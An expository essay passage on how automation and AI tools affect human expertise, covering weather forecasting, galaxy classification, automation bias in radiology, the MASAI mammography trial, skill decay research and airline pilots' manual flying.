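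The human eye "remained unsurpassed" at recognising patterns in bubble-chamber pictures, according to CERN Courier, even after laboratories had electronic equipment to digitise them. Computers replaced the scanners because physicists changed the detector. A rival tradition had always preferred electronic counters to photographs, partly to avoid relying on "fallible human scanners", as Times Higher Education's *The cloud men vs the counters* puts it. Its members also disliked Alvarez's factory-like way of working because, as Galison (1999) explains in *What can particle physicists count on?*, they felt they were not really experimenters unless they built, ran and analysed their own experiments. Their detectors eventually produced pictures too, which computers assembled from thousands of separate measurements, as American Scientist's *Image and Logic* (1998) describes. A physicist working with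 such a detector needs to know how the electronics and software can go wrong, and often learns this by simulating them.

The scanners' skill disappeared along with the bubble-chamber photographs, and it is hard to say that physics was worse off without it. But physicists did lose the chance to go back and look again at what the detector had picked up. The film recorded everything that crossed the chamber, including things nobody was looking for. At CERN's present collider, bunches of protons cross about 40 million times a second, and automatic triggers keep full records of only a few thousand of these crossings. If no trigger selects a certain kind of event, even a skilled scanner could not find it later, because there is no record of it.

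### Forecasters and their guidance

In weather forecasting, machines overtook people, at least on average. Forecasters once plotted observations on a map, drew the lines of equal pressure by hand and judged from experience how the weather systems would move. In the 1950s, computers began to calculate this movement from the laws of physics. In the 1970s, the US National Weather Service added model output statistics, a method that uses how a model's output has related to the observed weather in the past to predict, say, tomorrow's highest temperature in a particular town. A forecaster could then copy out a complete local forecast.

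In *Operational Forecasting Using Automated Guidance* (1977), Leonard Snellman, a senior scientist in the Weather Service's western region, described forecasters who could come to work, accept the computer's guidance, put it into words and go home without using their knowledge of meteorology. He thought many were doing this, and he called the growing habit "meteorological cancer". His warning was about how forecasters worked, and it did not include a test of whether they could still forecast alone. If they couldn't, the likely cause would be disuse.

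Forecasting offices score their forecasts, so there are good records of what people added to the guidance. In *Precipitation and Temperature Forecast Performance at the Weather Prediction Center* (2014), Novak and colleagues analysed two decades of forecasts from the American national centre. For rainfall of at least an inch on the following day, the forecasters beat the two main American models by 20 to 40% and the European model by 5 to 15%. They also improved on the statistical guidance for temperature, particularly when they changed it by 8 degrees Fahrenheit or more. But they did not beat the best guidance, which combined many model runs and corrected their known biases. Baars and Mass had found in 2005 that, for local forecasts, a simple average of the statistical guidance from several models did at least as well as the Weather Service's forecasters.

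The large corrections suggest that forecasters who departed far from the guidance usually had a reason, which might have reassured Snellman somewhat. But we can't tell from the records whether he was right about their skill, because forecasters see the guidance before they write the forecast, and their scores therefore measure the person and the computer together. A forecaster's unaided ability could have declined for twenty years while the published forecasts improved every year.

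Since 2025, weather forecasters have also had guidance from AI models. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running one operationally in February, alongside its physics-based model, and in July added a version that produces many alternative forecasts. NOAA, the American weather agency, introduced its own AI models in December. These models learn from decades of past weather how the atmosphere changes from one state to the next, and once trained they need far less computing than physics-based models. The European Centre reported that its AI model beat its physics-based one by up to 20% on some measures. NOAA reported that its first version improved predictions of tropical storms' tracks but was worse at predicting their strength.

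A forecaster who knows this can use one model for the track and another for the wind. Much of the job now consists of such choices, and making them well requires knowing how each model fails. Bonavita showed in 2024 that several leading AI models blur the smaller features of the weather and do not fully maintain the physical balances between, for example, wind and pressure. Zhang and colleagues found in *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2025) that the European Centre's physics-based model still did better than leading AI models on record heat, cold and wind. The AI models tended to underestimate record heat, presumably because their training data contained nothing like it.

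Forecasters also spend more of their time explaining to emergency managers, airports and road crews what a forecast means for them. This work is valuable, and people can do it well without being able to forecast. But recognising the days when the model should be distrusted requires the knowledge that Snellman saw going unused, and those days are rare, so forecasters get little practice.

### A hundred thousand pairs of eyes

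For most of the twentieth century, astronomers sorted galaxies by eye, judging whether each was a smooth ellipse or a spiral and how tightly a spiral's arms were wound. The Sloan Digital Sky Survey, which photographed about a quarter of the sky starting in 2000, supplied almost a million galaxies bright enough to sort, far too many for a few specialists. In July 2007 a group that included Kevin Schawinski and Chris Lintott at Oxford put the pictures on a website called Galaxy Zoo and asked the public to help.

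More than 100,000 volunteers classified galaxies for the Galaxy Zoo project. Lintott and colleagues reported in 2008 that the volunteers had made over 40 million classifications, and that their combined verdicts agreed well with those of professional astronomers. Combining verdicts removed individuals' random mistakes but not the mistakes that people share, such as the canals astronomers once reported on Mars. The volunteers reported more anticlockwise spiral galaxies than clockwise ones, which would have been a startling fact about the universe if real. When the team showed them mirror images, they still reported more anticlockwise spirals, so the excess came from how the volunteers saw the images.

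Neural networks then learned the task from the volunteers' answers. Dieleman, Willett and Dambre reported in 2015 that their network matched the volunteers' answers more than 99% of the time on questions where the volunteers had strongly agreed. Later networks classified millions of galaxies that no volunteer had looked at. Human skill survives in these networks because people's judgements, including any uncorrected shared bias, define what counts as a right answer. The networks also answer only the questions that the volunteers answered, so an astronomer with a new question has to find people to label new examples.

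Hanny van Arkel, a Dutch schoolteacher, was classifying galaxies on a website in August 2007 when she noticed a blue smudge beside one of them. The site had asked her only about the galaxy, but she asked on its forum what the smudge was, and nobody knew. It became known as Hanny's Voorwerp ("object" in Dutch). Astronomers found that it was a huge cloud of gas lit up by radiation from the centre of the neighbouring galaxy. That centre now looks much too faint to light the cloud. The usual explanation is that the centre was a quasar, an extremely bright galactic core, which faded within roughly the last hundred thousand years, while its older light was still reaching the cloud.

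The survey's software had processed the same image years earlier without anyone remarking on the smudge, and a network trained on Galaxy Zoo's questions would have had no way to report it. Van Arkel needed no training in astronomy to notice it. She had seen enough ordinary galaxies to have some sense of what was usual, and she was free to be curious. Once she had pointed it out, astronomers knew what to search for. Keel and colleagues asked volunteers to examine thousands of galaxies with active cores, and in 2012 reported 19 with similar, mostly smaller, clouds. That search took patience and a clear description of the target, and a machine could have done much of it.

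The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile makes the question more urgent. It compares each new image with an older one of the same patch of sky and sends out an alert for everything that has changed. It issued its first alerts, about 800,000, in February 2026, and expects to reach around seven million a night. Software has to select which ones people see. The Voorwerp hardly changes over a human lifetime, so it would not have produced an alert and would have stayed in the archive among billions of other objects.

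Several groups have therefore built software to look for anything unusual. Commonly, a neural network reduces each image to a list of numbers, and the software picks out the images whose numbers lie far from the rest. This tends to turn up satellite trails and camera faults, which are unusual but of little interest to astronomers. In the program Astronomaly, a person rates how interesting a sample of the unusual images is, and the program uses the ratings to reorder the others. Etsebeth and colleagues applied it to about 4 million galaxies and in 2024 reported 1,635 genuine anomalies among the 2,000 highest-ranked images. Of these, 1,609 were probably merging galaxies and 8 were possible gravitational lenses, both well-known types. The other 18 were unidentified objects with highly unusual shapes.

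O'Ryan and Gómez used a similar program to search nearly 100 million small images from the Hubble Space Telescope's archive in two or three days. They reported more than a thousand anomalies, over 800 of which no one had described before. Most were again mergers, lenses and other recognised kinds, but a few dozen fitted no existing class.

These results show that software can find objects nobody described in advance, in archives too large for any crowd of volunteers to search. That answers the strongest version of the worry, that software can find only what somebody has specified. Neither study shows how many strange objects the software ranked too low for anyone to see, so we don't know whether it would have missed the Voorwerp. In both studies, people taught the program which kinds of strangeness were worth finding, then looked through the top of the list and decided what was new. To do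 that, they had to know the ordinary kinds of galaxy very well, as Blackett said of particle tracks.

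## How does a machine's suggestion change what an expert sees?

The astronomers' software selects which images a person sees. Medical software more often shows the reader the whole image and adds information such as a box around a spot in the lung or a cancer score for each breast. Researchers have measured readers' performance with the software on and found that it changes where they look, how much of the image they search and how they interpret the spots they notice. Software that sorts images can also change how rare tumours are among the images a reader sees, which affects how many of them the reader finds.

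### Where readers look

Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), tracked the eyes of 12 breast-screening radiologists as they read mammograms (breast X-rays) from 150 women, half of whom had cancer. The radiologists read the mammograms with and without an approved AI system that scored suspicious regions from 1 to 100. With the AI, they looked at the cancers for an average of 5.4 seconds instead of 4.4, and their gaze covered 9.5% of the breast instead of 11.1%.

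The radiologists also read more accurately with the AI on. Their AUC, the chance that a reader rates a random case with cancer as more suspicious than a random healthy one, rose from 0.93 to 0.97. They did not look at the cancers any sooner, so the AI probably helped more by making them look longer at something they would otherwise have passed over than by showing them where to look.

Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, got a partly different result with chest X-rays. They showed three radiologists boxes that supposedly came from an AI but that the researchers had arranged. When a box correctly marked a nodule, the radiologists looked at the nodule 1.3 seconds sooner and for 1.3 seconds longer than without boxes. But their gaze also covered about 10 percentage points more of the lungs. All three read the images with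 boxes first and without them at least two weeks later, so they may have searched more the first time because the images were new.

Both experiments suggest that readers spend longer on a place the software has marked, but their results differ on whether readers neglect the rest of the image.

### What happens to the unmarked places

Searching less does no harm if the software has marked everything that matters. In *Is there a safety-net effect with computer-aided detection (CAD)?*, Du-Crow, Warren and colleagues (2019) asked whether people search less thoroughly just because they know help is coming. The question was practical because, according to the 2009 review *Modern Breast Cancer Detection*, the US Food and Drug Administration required radiologists to read a mammogram before seeing the software's marks.

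In one study, 52 non-experts searched 100 synthetic images for clusters of tiny calcium deposits, which can be a sign of breast cancer. When participants expected marks to appear after their first search, they looked at less of the image during that search. They still found more of the marked clusters than they did without help, and about as many of the unmarked ones. Searching less of the image at first therefore did not measurably reduce the number of clusters they found, perhaps because they got a second look when the marks appeared.

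The machine's suggestions may impair some readers more than others. In the experiment by Matsumoto and colleagues, 12 of the X-rays showed a nodule but had no box. One radiologist, with five years of experience, missed ten of these nodules, far more than the same radiologist missed without boxes. The other two did slightly better in the session with boxes. Twelve images are too few to establish how often this happens, but an average over all three readers would have hidden this radiologist's result.

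In colonoscopy, software can mark possible polyps on live video from inside the bowel. Troya and colleagues studied endoscopists' eye movements with such software in 2022. Levartovsky and Kopylov describe the results in a letter printed beside one by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025). With the software on, endoscopists moved their eyes a shorter distance over the bowel wall and more often mistook normal tissue for polyps. Levartovsky and Kopylov conclude that the endoscopists were waiting for the software's marks instead of searching systematically.

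They may be right, but shorter eye travel is ambiguous. *Eye tracking technology in endoscopy* reports that endoscopists who find more growths tend to look more at the edges of the screen and of the bowel, and someone who waits for a mark may neglect the edges. But *Eye movement patterns associated with colorectal adenoma detection* links slow eye movements to finding more growths, because an endoscopist whose gaze jumps quickly can pass over a small one without recognising it. Endoscopists whose eyes travel less may simply be moving them more slowly.

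### Following the machine's label

Software can also suggest how to interpret a finding. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The researchers chose a suggested grade for each mammogram and presented it as an AI system's. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

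When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience chose the right grade about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the inexperienced radiologists chose the right grade 20% of the time, the moderately experienced 25% and the very experienced 46%. The very experienced radiologists had worked for more than 15 years on average, according to Inside Precision Medicine.

Wrong advice may account for only part of the drop. The radiologists received a suggestion for every mammogram, so the experiment compares wrong advice with right advice, and right advice presumably raised their scores. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, also warns against applying the figures directly to practice because the system was simulated.

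*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) compared wrong advice with no advice, using a real product, mdbrain version 4. Nine radiologists looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in arteries, on 20 brain scans from 2021 to 2023. The program put at least one false mark on half of the scans. The three inexperienced radiologists were certain that 63% of the falsely marked places were clear when they saw the scans without the marks, but only 23% when they saw them with the marks. For the three moderately experienced radiologists, the figure fell from 60% to 47%, which could be chance, and for the three very experienced radiologists it stayed at 63%.

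This suggests that Dratsch and colleagues' result for experts doesn't hold everywhere. But the experiment included only three experts, and the software's errors were all false marks, which an expert can check by looking closely at the artery. The experiment did not test whether experts would overlook an aneurysm that the software missed. Many of the readers weren't very worried about that, because they assumed the makers had designed the product to miss very little.

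The same software also helped the inexperienced readers, who found 69% of the aneurysms without it and all of them with it. A changed report does not always mean the reader saw something different. Two radiologists said they would feel obliged to follow up the software's findings for legal reasons, even if they doubted there was an aneurysm.

Software can also influence a reader by marking nothing. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, had three radiologists read mammograms taken between 2010 and 2013 from 758 women, half of whom had cancer. The radiologists read them first without AI and then, six weeks later, with Lunit's Insight MMG, a commercial system. With the AI, they found 16 cancers they had missed before, but missed 39 they had found. When they changed their minds after seeing the AI's results, they nearly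 always dropped a suspicion. They did this most readily when the signs were subtle, such as a slight distortion of the tissue.

With the AI, the radiologists became better at telling cancer from healthy tissue, but also stricter about reporting it. The share of cancers they found fell from 81% to 75%, while the share of healthy women they wrongly recalled for more tests fell much further, from 33% to 14%. These rates imply that d′, the signal-detection measure of sensitivity, rose from about 1.3 to about 1.8. The researchers had set the AI's threshold to suit ordinary screening, where cancer is rare, and the radiologists moved towards that threshold. This might be reasonable in ordinary screening, but among these women it left cancers unreported.

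### When there is rarely anything to find

People are worse at finding things they seldom come across, even without a machine. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) showed this in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* by having people look for tools in cluttered pictures. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. They also decided much faster that a picture contained no tool when tools were rare.

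*Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) offered a less worrying explanation. When targets are rare, people get used to answering quickly, and they correct many of their misses if given the chance. A radiologist reading a mammogram can look for as long as necessary, so the effect might not matter much in a hospital.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether radiologists miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Over nine months at a hospital, they slipped 100 extra mammograms, 50 of them with cancer, into the normal work of 14 radiologists. This raised the share of mammograms with cancer only from about 0.3% to about 1%, and none of the radiologists reported noticing anything. They missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory, where half showed cancer, and missed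 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the radiologists had missed at work. The mammograms carried marks from detection software in both settings, so the marks did not prevent the misses.

The researchers acknowledge that the laboratory differed from the clinic in other ways. They argue that motivation is an unlikely explanation, since radiologists would presumably try harder when they thought the patients were real.

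A stricter criterion explains some of the difference, but perhaps not all of it. The radiologists wrongly suspected cancer in 20% of the healthy women at work and 27% in the laboratory, a difference that could be due to chance. Taken at face value, these figures give a d′ of about 1.4 at work and 1.8 in the laboratory, but a change in the criterion alone would not affect d′. *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) describes an account in which people who rarely find anything also stop searching sooner. Stopping too soon would lower d′ because they would miss some of the evidence.

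Some signs of disease are much rarer than the disease itself. In a game modelled on airport security, players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. A radiologist who is good at finding common kinds of tumour may therefore still miss an unusual one.

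This matters for AI because software often sorts images by risk before anyone reads them, which makes cancer more common in one pile and rarer in another. In a study by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues, radiologists reading mammograms without AI found 81% of the cancers and wrongly recalled 33% of the healthy women. The radiologists who had originally read the same mammograms in ordinary screening found 61% and wrongly recalled 2%. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the study's radiologists gradually realised how common cancer was and became readier to report it. The comparison is imperfect, because the original radiologists also knew about the patients' symptoms and earlier biopsies. If that explanation is right, a radiologist reading the low-risk pile should become more reluctant to report cancer, including any cancer that the software has wrongly scored as low-risk.

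### Mammography software from 1998 to MASAI

Computer-aided detection shows how these effects combine in practice. US regulators approved it for mammography in 1998, and its use with the country's digital screening mammograms rose from 5% in 2003 to 83% in 2012, according to *Computer-Aided Detection for Breast Cancer Screening in Clinical Settings*. Early results looked good. In one study described in *Modern Breast Cancer Detection*, radiologists found 19.5% more cancers after they began using the software, while the share of women they recalled rose from 6.5% to 7.7%.

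A small experiment from 2003 gives a reason to doubt that detection software helps radiologists tell cancers from healthy cases. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 mammograms that screeners had passed as clear, including 31 from women whose cancer came to light before their next screening. With the software, the radiologists identified cancer in 42% of the readings where it was present, up from 32%, but they also recalled 24% of the healthy cases, up from 17%. Their d′, a measure of how well they distinguished the two groups, was about 0.5 both with and without the software. The increase in cancers found was no larger than one would expect if the radiologists had simply become more willing to recall women.

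Larger American studies were just as discouraging. Joshua Fenton, a family physician, reported in 2007 that the software was associated with lower accuracy and no change in the detection of invasive cancers. In 2011 he reported that it increased recalls, according to Yee in *Breast CAD's effectiveness questioned again in new study*. In 2015 the largest study up to that time, by Constance Lehman and colleagues, found no increase in cancer detection. Fenton argued that Medicare, the American public insurance scheme for older people, should stop paying for the software, according to Imaging Technology News (2015).

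False marks were probably a large part of the problem. The software in the 2003 experiment made an average of 2.8 marks per woman. At that rate, a thousand women would have about 2,800 marks, though only three or four of the women would be likely to have cancer, according to the North American figures in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. Radiologists learned to disregard most of the marks. In one study they rejected 97.4% of them, and Nishikawa, Schmidt and Linver (2012) found in *Clinically missed cancer* that radiologists ignored more than two-thirds of the software's prompts. Someone who has to dismiss so many false marks will sometimes dismiss a correct one. This is the opposite of automation bias, and *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a statement by several radiology societies, calls it algorithmic aversion.

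More recent software has done better. The best evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI between April 2021 and December 2022. AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* described it in early 2026 as the only randomised trial of AI-supported mammography screening to have reported results. In ordinary Swedish screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, software called Transpara, according to Femtech Insider, marked suspicious places and gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists read it. Radiologists in the AI group found 29% more cancers and had 44% less reading to do, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

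*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports the trial's final results. Doctors diagnosed 1.55 interval cancers per thousand women with AI and 1.76 without. Interval cancers are those diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last one. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial did not establish the reduction that a press report by ecancer described. It showed that AI-supported screening was not much worse on this measure and may have been better.

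The evidence on detection is stronger. Screening found 80.5% of the cancers with AI and 73.8% without, while 98.5% of healthy women correctly got a clear result in both groups. If the AI had only made radiologists more willing to suspect cancer, false alarms would also have risen, as they did in the 2003 experiment. The radiologists and software together must therefore have been better at telling cancer from healthy tissue than radiologists without it.

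The trial can't show how much of the gain came from the marks, because the AI also decided which mammograms got a second reader. Cancers were presumably more common in those mammograms, which may have made the radiologists more alert. MASAI probably succeeded where the older systems had failed mainly because its software was better, but the radiologists also used it differently.

### Why these errors are not evidence of lost skill

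A reader can defer to software without having lost any skill. The experts in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues followed the false grades, but deskilling can hardly be the reason, because fifty mammograms are too few to make someone lose skill built over 15 years.

The radiologist who missed ten of the 12 unmarked nodules is a more direct example. At least two weeks later, that radiologist read the same X-rays without boxes and found eight of the 12. If the radiologist had lost the skill, removing the boxes would not have restored it.

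Good results with the machine on do not show that experts have kept their skill, either. MASAI's figures, like the weather forecasters' scores, measure people and software together, so they would not show whether the radiologists had become worse at reading mammograms unaided.

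## Which skills fade when automation does the work?

Much of the testing for deskilling has been done in aviation, because researchers can turn off the automation in a simulator without endangering anyone. Psychologists have also measured for decades how skills fade when people stop using them altogether, which gives some idea of what to expect when a machine does part of the work.

### How fast an unused skill fades

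Psychologists call the loss of a trained skill through lack of use "skill decay". In a typical experiment, they train people, test them, and test them again after days or months without practice. Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998), in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, pooled 178 such results. On average, scores fell by almost one standard deviation. After more than a year without practice, they fell by about 1.3 standard deviations (the paper's summary gives 1.4). If scores follow a bell curve, a drop of 1.3 means the average person would score lower than about 90% of the group did at the end of training.

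Longer gaps in practice generally brought larger losses, but not always. People tested after one to two weeks had lost 1.5 standard deviations, while those tested after one to three months had lost only 0.65. Skills don't recover just because more time passes, so this presumably reflects differences between the tasks in the experiments. Only three of the results covered gaps of more than a year.

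A much larger analysis, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), pooled 1,344 results on skills that involve some physical movement. People who didn't use their skills lost half of their training gains in accuracy after about six and a half months, and half of their gains in speed after about 13 months. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, a smaller analysis of training relevant to workplaces, found an average loss of only 0.38 standard deviations and no clear linear relationship between the loss and the time without use. Unused skills fade, but estimates of how fast vary a lot.

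The kind of task matters too. Arthur and colleagues found an average loss of 0.75 standard deviations for physical tasks and 1.15 for cognitive ones. They counted tasks that involve perceptual input and decisions as cognitive, so reading an X-ray would presumably belong there. But they did not set out to study perceptual skills, and they suggested testing whether these fade at a different rate. *Is AI making us stupid?* (Cash, Kelly and colleagues, 2026), a short review of what AI may do to people's thinking, still lists a version of this question as open.

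The experiments that Arthur and colleagues pooled can't tell us much about whether 20 years of practice protects a radiologist's skill. Psychologists call practice beyond the point of first getting a task right "overlearning", and earlier reviewers thought it protected a skill more than anything else did. Its effect looked weak in the pooled results, but Arthur and colleagues warn against relying on this. Only 30 of the results came with any information on overlearning, and the amount of extra practice varied little. People also go on learning after their first perfect attempt, so some of what researchers call overlearning may be ordinary learning.

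In studies that tested skills twice, people kept far more of their skill when the second test took place under the same conditions as the first. Only four results came from tests under different conditions, so the size of the difference is very uncertain. Someone who has worked with software for years and then takes a test without it is also working under unfamiliar conditions. This is a reason for caution in testing such people, because part of any drop in their score might disappear after a few days of getting used to the change.

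People who work with automation usually keep practising part of a skill and may lose only the part they no longer practise. In *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development without performers' awareness?*, Macnamara and colleagues (2024) argue that such a loss could go unnoticed by both the worker and the employer. They reason that a skill needs regular practice, and that an AI assistant reduces this practice but hides the decline by keeping the results good. They base this argument on earlier research on skills and automation, and do not test it on people using AI.

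### Switching off the automation in a 747

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots had flown an average of 17,844 hours, including 623 in the past year, and had spent 73% of their flying time in aircraft with a computer that handles navigation.

An experiment published in 1971 had given Casner and colleagues an idea of what they might find. Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly on instruments, then kept them from flying for four months. Afterwards, the pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls well, but they were much worse at remembering procedures, picturing where the aircraft was and recognising abnormal situations.

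In the 747 experiment, the pilots first flew with all the automation on, including the autopilot, which moved the controls, and the autothrottle, which managed the engines. Then they moved the controls by hand but followed the flight director, a display that shows which way to steer. Next they flew by hand without the flight director and had to work out what to do from the basic instruments. In a separate test, they also lost the flight management computer, which follows a programmed route and shows the aircraft's position on a map, and had to navigate by radio beacons. A second pilot, working for the researchers, carried out instructions but offered no advice.

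The pilots flew fairly well by hand. During the arrival, with all the automation on, they were more than 10 knots off their assigned speed 8% of the time and more than 300 feet off their assigned altitude 2% of the time. With the autopilot off, these figures rose to 23% and 10%. With the flight director off as well, they were 15% and 10%. None of these differences was statistically significant, though an experiment with 16 pilots could easily miss a modest decline. On the approach to the runway without either aid, one pilot drifted too far to the side and two strayed from the correct angle of descent. They noticed quickly and broke off the landing.

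They had more trouble when they had to abandon a landing and climb away, a busy few minutes. They missed 12 of 32 speed assignments in one of the two hand-flown conditions and only two in the other. It is unclear which condition gave them more trouble, because the paper's table lists the higher figure for flying without the flight director, while its text lists it for flying with one.

The pilots did worse at navigating without the computer. All 16 had learned to navigate by radio beacons, but none had practised it recently. Only one had difficulty tuning the radio to a beacon, and only one had difficulty flying to it, so most still knew how to work the equipment. But they struggled to keep track of where they were and what to do next. Four pilots failed to descend to an altitude they had read from the chart and said aloud. Four did not set the final course to the runway, which was printed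 on the chart. Seven misjudged the point at which they had to land or climb away, three descended below the permitted minimum, and six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing. Only one pilot made none of these errors.

Casner and colleagues also secretly disabled the system that warns pilots about instrument failures, then introduced three failures. In the first two, the pilot's own altimeter or heading indicator was wrong, but others in the cockpit were right. In the third, every airspeed reading in the cockpit was wrong.

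| Failure | Remarked on a problem | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagged | 16 of 16 | 11 of 16 | 13 of 16 | 12 strayed from their altitude |
| Heading indicator was off | 15 of 16 | 10 of 16 | 9 of 16 | 6 strayed from their heading |
| All airspeed readings were wrong | 16 of 16 | 15 of 16 | 15 of 16 | 15 set off a stall warning |

Nearly all the pilots noticed that something was wrong, and most eventually worked out what, but often too late to prevent the consequences. When the altimeter lagged, 12 pilots followed it even though the flight director's guidance was correct. All five pilots who didn't check another altimeter strayed from their altitude. When the airspeed readings were wrong, half the pilots resolved the problem after no more than two stall warnings, while the others had between four and 13. Fourteen of the 16 lowered the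 nose at the first warning, as they should, but only five added power.

In this experiment, the pilots' perceptual skills held up best. They could still scan their instruments and notice an odd reading. They had more difficulty combining readings into a picture of the aircraft's position and working out which of two conflicting instruments to believe. Radiologists take a similar step when they go from noticing a shadow to deciding what it is. The comparison is limited, because an altimeter is much easier to read than a chest X-ray, and pilots in an experiment probably expect something to go wrong.

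The experiment does not prove that the pilots had lost any skill. Casner and colleagues had no scores from before the pilots began using automation, and no comparison group that had never used it. The pilots said they had trained thoroughly in beacon navigation, but nobody knows how many mistakes they would have made at the time. Finding one's position without a map may also be harder than holding a speed, so pilots might make more errors at it even if both skills had faded equally. The 1971 experiment makes real loss more plausible, because it tested the same people before and after four months without flying and found a similar split, but it doesn't show that automation has the same effect as not flying.

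### When pilots stop following along

If automation erodes a skill by removing practice, pilots who keep working through the problem in their heads while the computer solves it should lose less of that skill. Casner and colleagues tried to test this by having an experimenter ask pilots, about every two minutes, whether they were thinking about the task at hand, the flight more broadly or something unrelated. With all the automation on, they were thinking about something unrelated 20% of the time. This fell to 12% when they took over the controls and to 7% when they also lost the flight director.

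Pilots whose minds wandered more made more errors when navigating without the computer, with a correlation of 0.56 (1 is a perfect relationship, and 0 is none). They also had more stall warnings, with a correlation of 0.76. Mind-wandering had no measurable relationship with how well the pilots flew by hand.

Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who let their minds wander had fallen out of the habit of following the flight, and that their navigation skills had weakened as a result. This would explain why automation seems to harm some pilots much more than others. But less able or less conscientious pilots might daydream more and navigate worse without either causing the other. The pilots who daydreamed may also have been distracted on the day of the test, which would lower their scores without any lasting loss of skill. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to change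 how closely pilots follow the automation over months, then test them without it.

Werfelman (2015), in *Use It or Lose It*, reports on a companion study from the same simulator sessions, in which pilots' minds sometimes wandered during uneventful periods. The designers had meant the automation to give pilots more time to think about the next part of the flight. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that automation leaves people the hardest problems while taking away the practice they need to solve them.

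### Do hand-flying skills fade after all?

A larger experiment seems to contradict the finding that pilots keep their hand-eye skills. Haslbeck and Hörmann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, asked 126 randomly selected airline pilots to fly a runway approach by hand, using only the basic instruments. The four groups were short-haul captains, short-haul first officers, long-haul captains and long-haul first officers. Long-haul pilots make only a few flights a month, so they get much less practice at landing.

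The long-haul pilots followed the correct path less precisely. Recent practice predicted precision much better than total flying experience, experience on the aircraft type or time since flight school. A long-haul captain with thousands of hours may therefore fly a less precise approach than a first officer who lands several times a week.

Both results can be true because the experiments measured different things. Casner and colleagues counted only errors large enough to matter in operation, such as being more than 300 feet off the assigned altitude. Haslbeck and Hörmann measured the average distance from the ideal path, which also includes small deviations. A pilot can become noticeably less precise and still stay within the limits. Casner and colleagues described their pilots as somewhat rusty at hand-flying.

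The 747 experiment was also unlikely to show what practice does, because its pilots varied so little in how they practised. They all flew the same large aircraft, and only two said they even sometimes practised without both the autopilot and the flight director. Haslbeck and Hörmann compared pilots whose routines differed a great deal.

Their result is better evidence about practice than about automation. The title blames automation for eroding the skill, but long-haul pilots also land less often because their flights are longer, which would be true even without automation. Short-haul pilots use autopilots as well. The groups may also have differed in other ways, since the researchers could not assign pilots to fleets at random. Still, a skill that depends so heavily on recent use would presumably suffer if an autopilot handled most landings.

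### What pilots forget after a year or two away

Researchers can also study disuse in pilots who have stopped flying. In *Cognitive Skill Degradation*, a 2024 study done at the aerospace company Honeywell for the US Federal Aviation Administration, Lubold, Finseth and colleagues compared three groups of eight pilots. One group was flying regularly, one had last flown their type of aircraft 6 to 12 months earlier, and one had last flown it 12 to 24 months earlier. All 24 pilots flew from Phoenix to Los Angeles in a simulator, half in an Airbus A320 and half in a Boeing 737, and explained what they were thinking.

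The differences were slight. All the pilots met the speed and altitude limits well enough to stay on the route, and landed safely. Pilots who had been away knew as much as the others about how an aircraft performs, the terrain around Phoenix and the traffic at Los Angeles. But some could not remember where in the flight computer to find a number they knew they needed, or how the computer interacts with the autopilot. They took 5 to 8 seconds longer to act on a request from air traffic control during the climb. Gathering information, combining it and estimating seemed to suffer more than predicting, planning or communicating.

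This partly agrees with what Casner and colleagues found, since pilots in both studies struggled to put information together. But the pilots in the newer study had forgotten how to use the automation, which the 747 pilots used every day. Operating a machine is also a skill, and it seems to fade with disuse much as older skills do. If a hospital took away its doctors' software for a year, they might become better at reading images unaided but clumsier with the software.

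Time away from flying did not explain all the errors. Half the pilots entered the wrong information when air traffic control told them to circle and wait, and those who flew regularly did no better. One regular pilot and one who had been away for more than a year forgot to retract the speed brakes, panels on the wings that slow the aircraft. Without the regular pilots for comparison, the researchers might have blamed such lapses on time away.

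Eleven of the pilots who had been away returned for a second test five months later. Some now refused air traffic control's request during the climb because they did not want to do the arithmetic. Of the five who accepted it, three misjudged how fast they needed to climb. Ten landed normally, and one had to abandon the landing because the wing flaps were not in the right position. Testing the same people twice makes the comparison more reliable, but the researchers changed some details of the flight and did not retest pilots who had kept flying.

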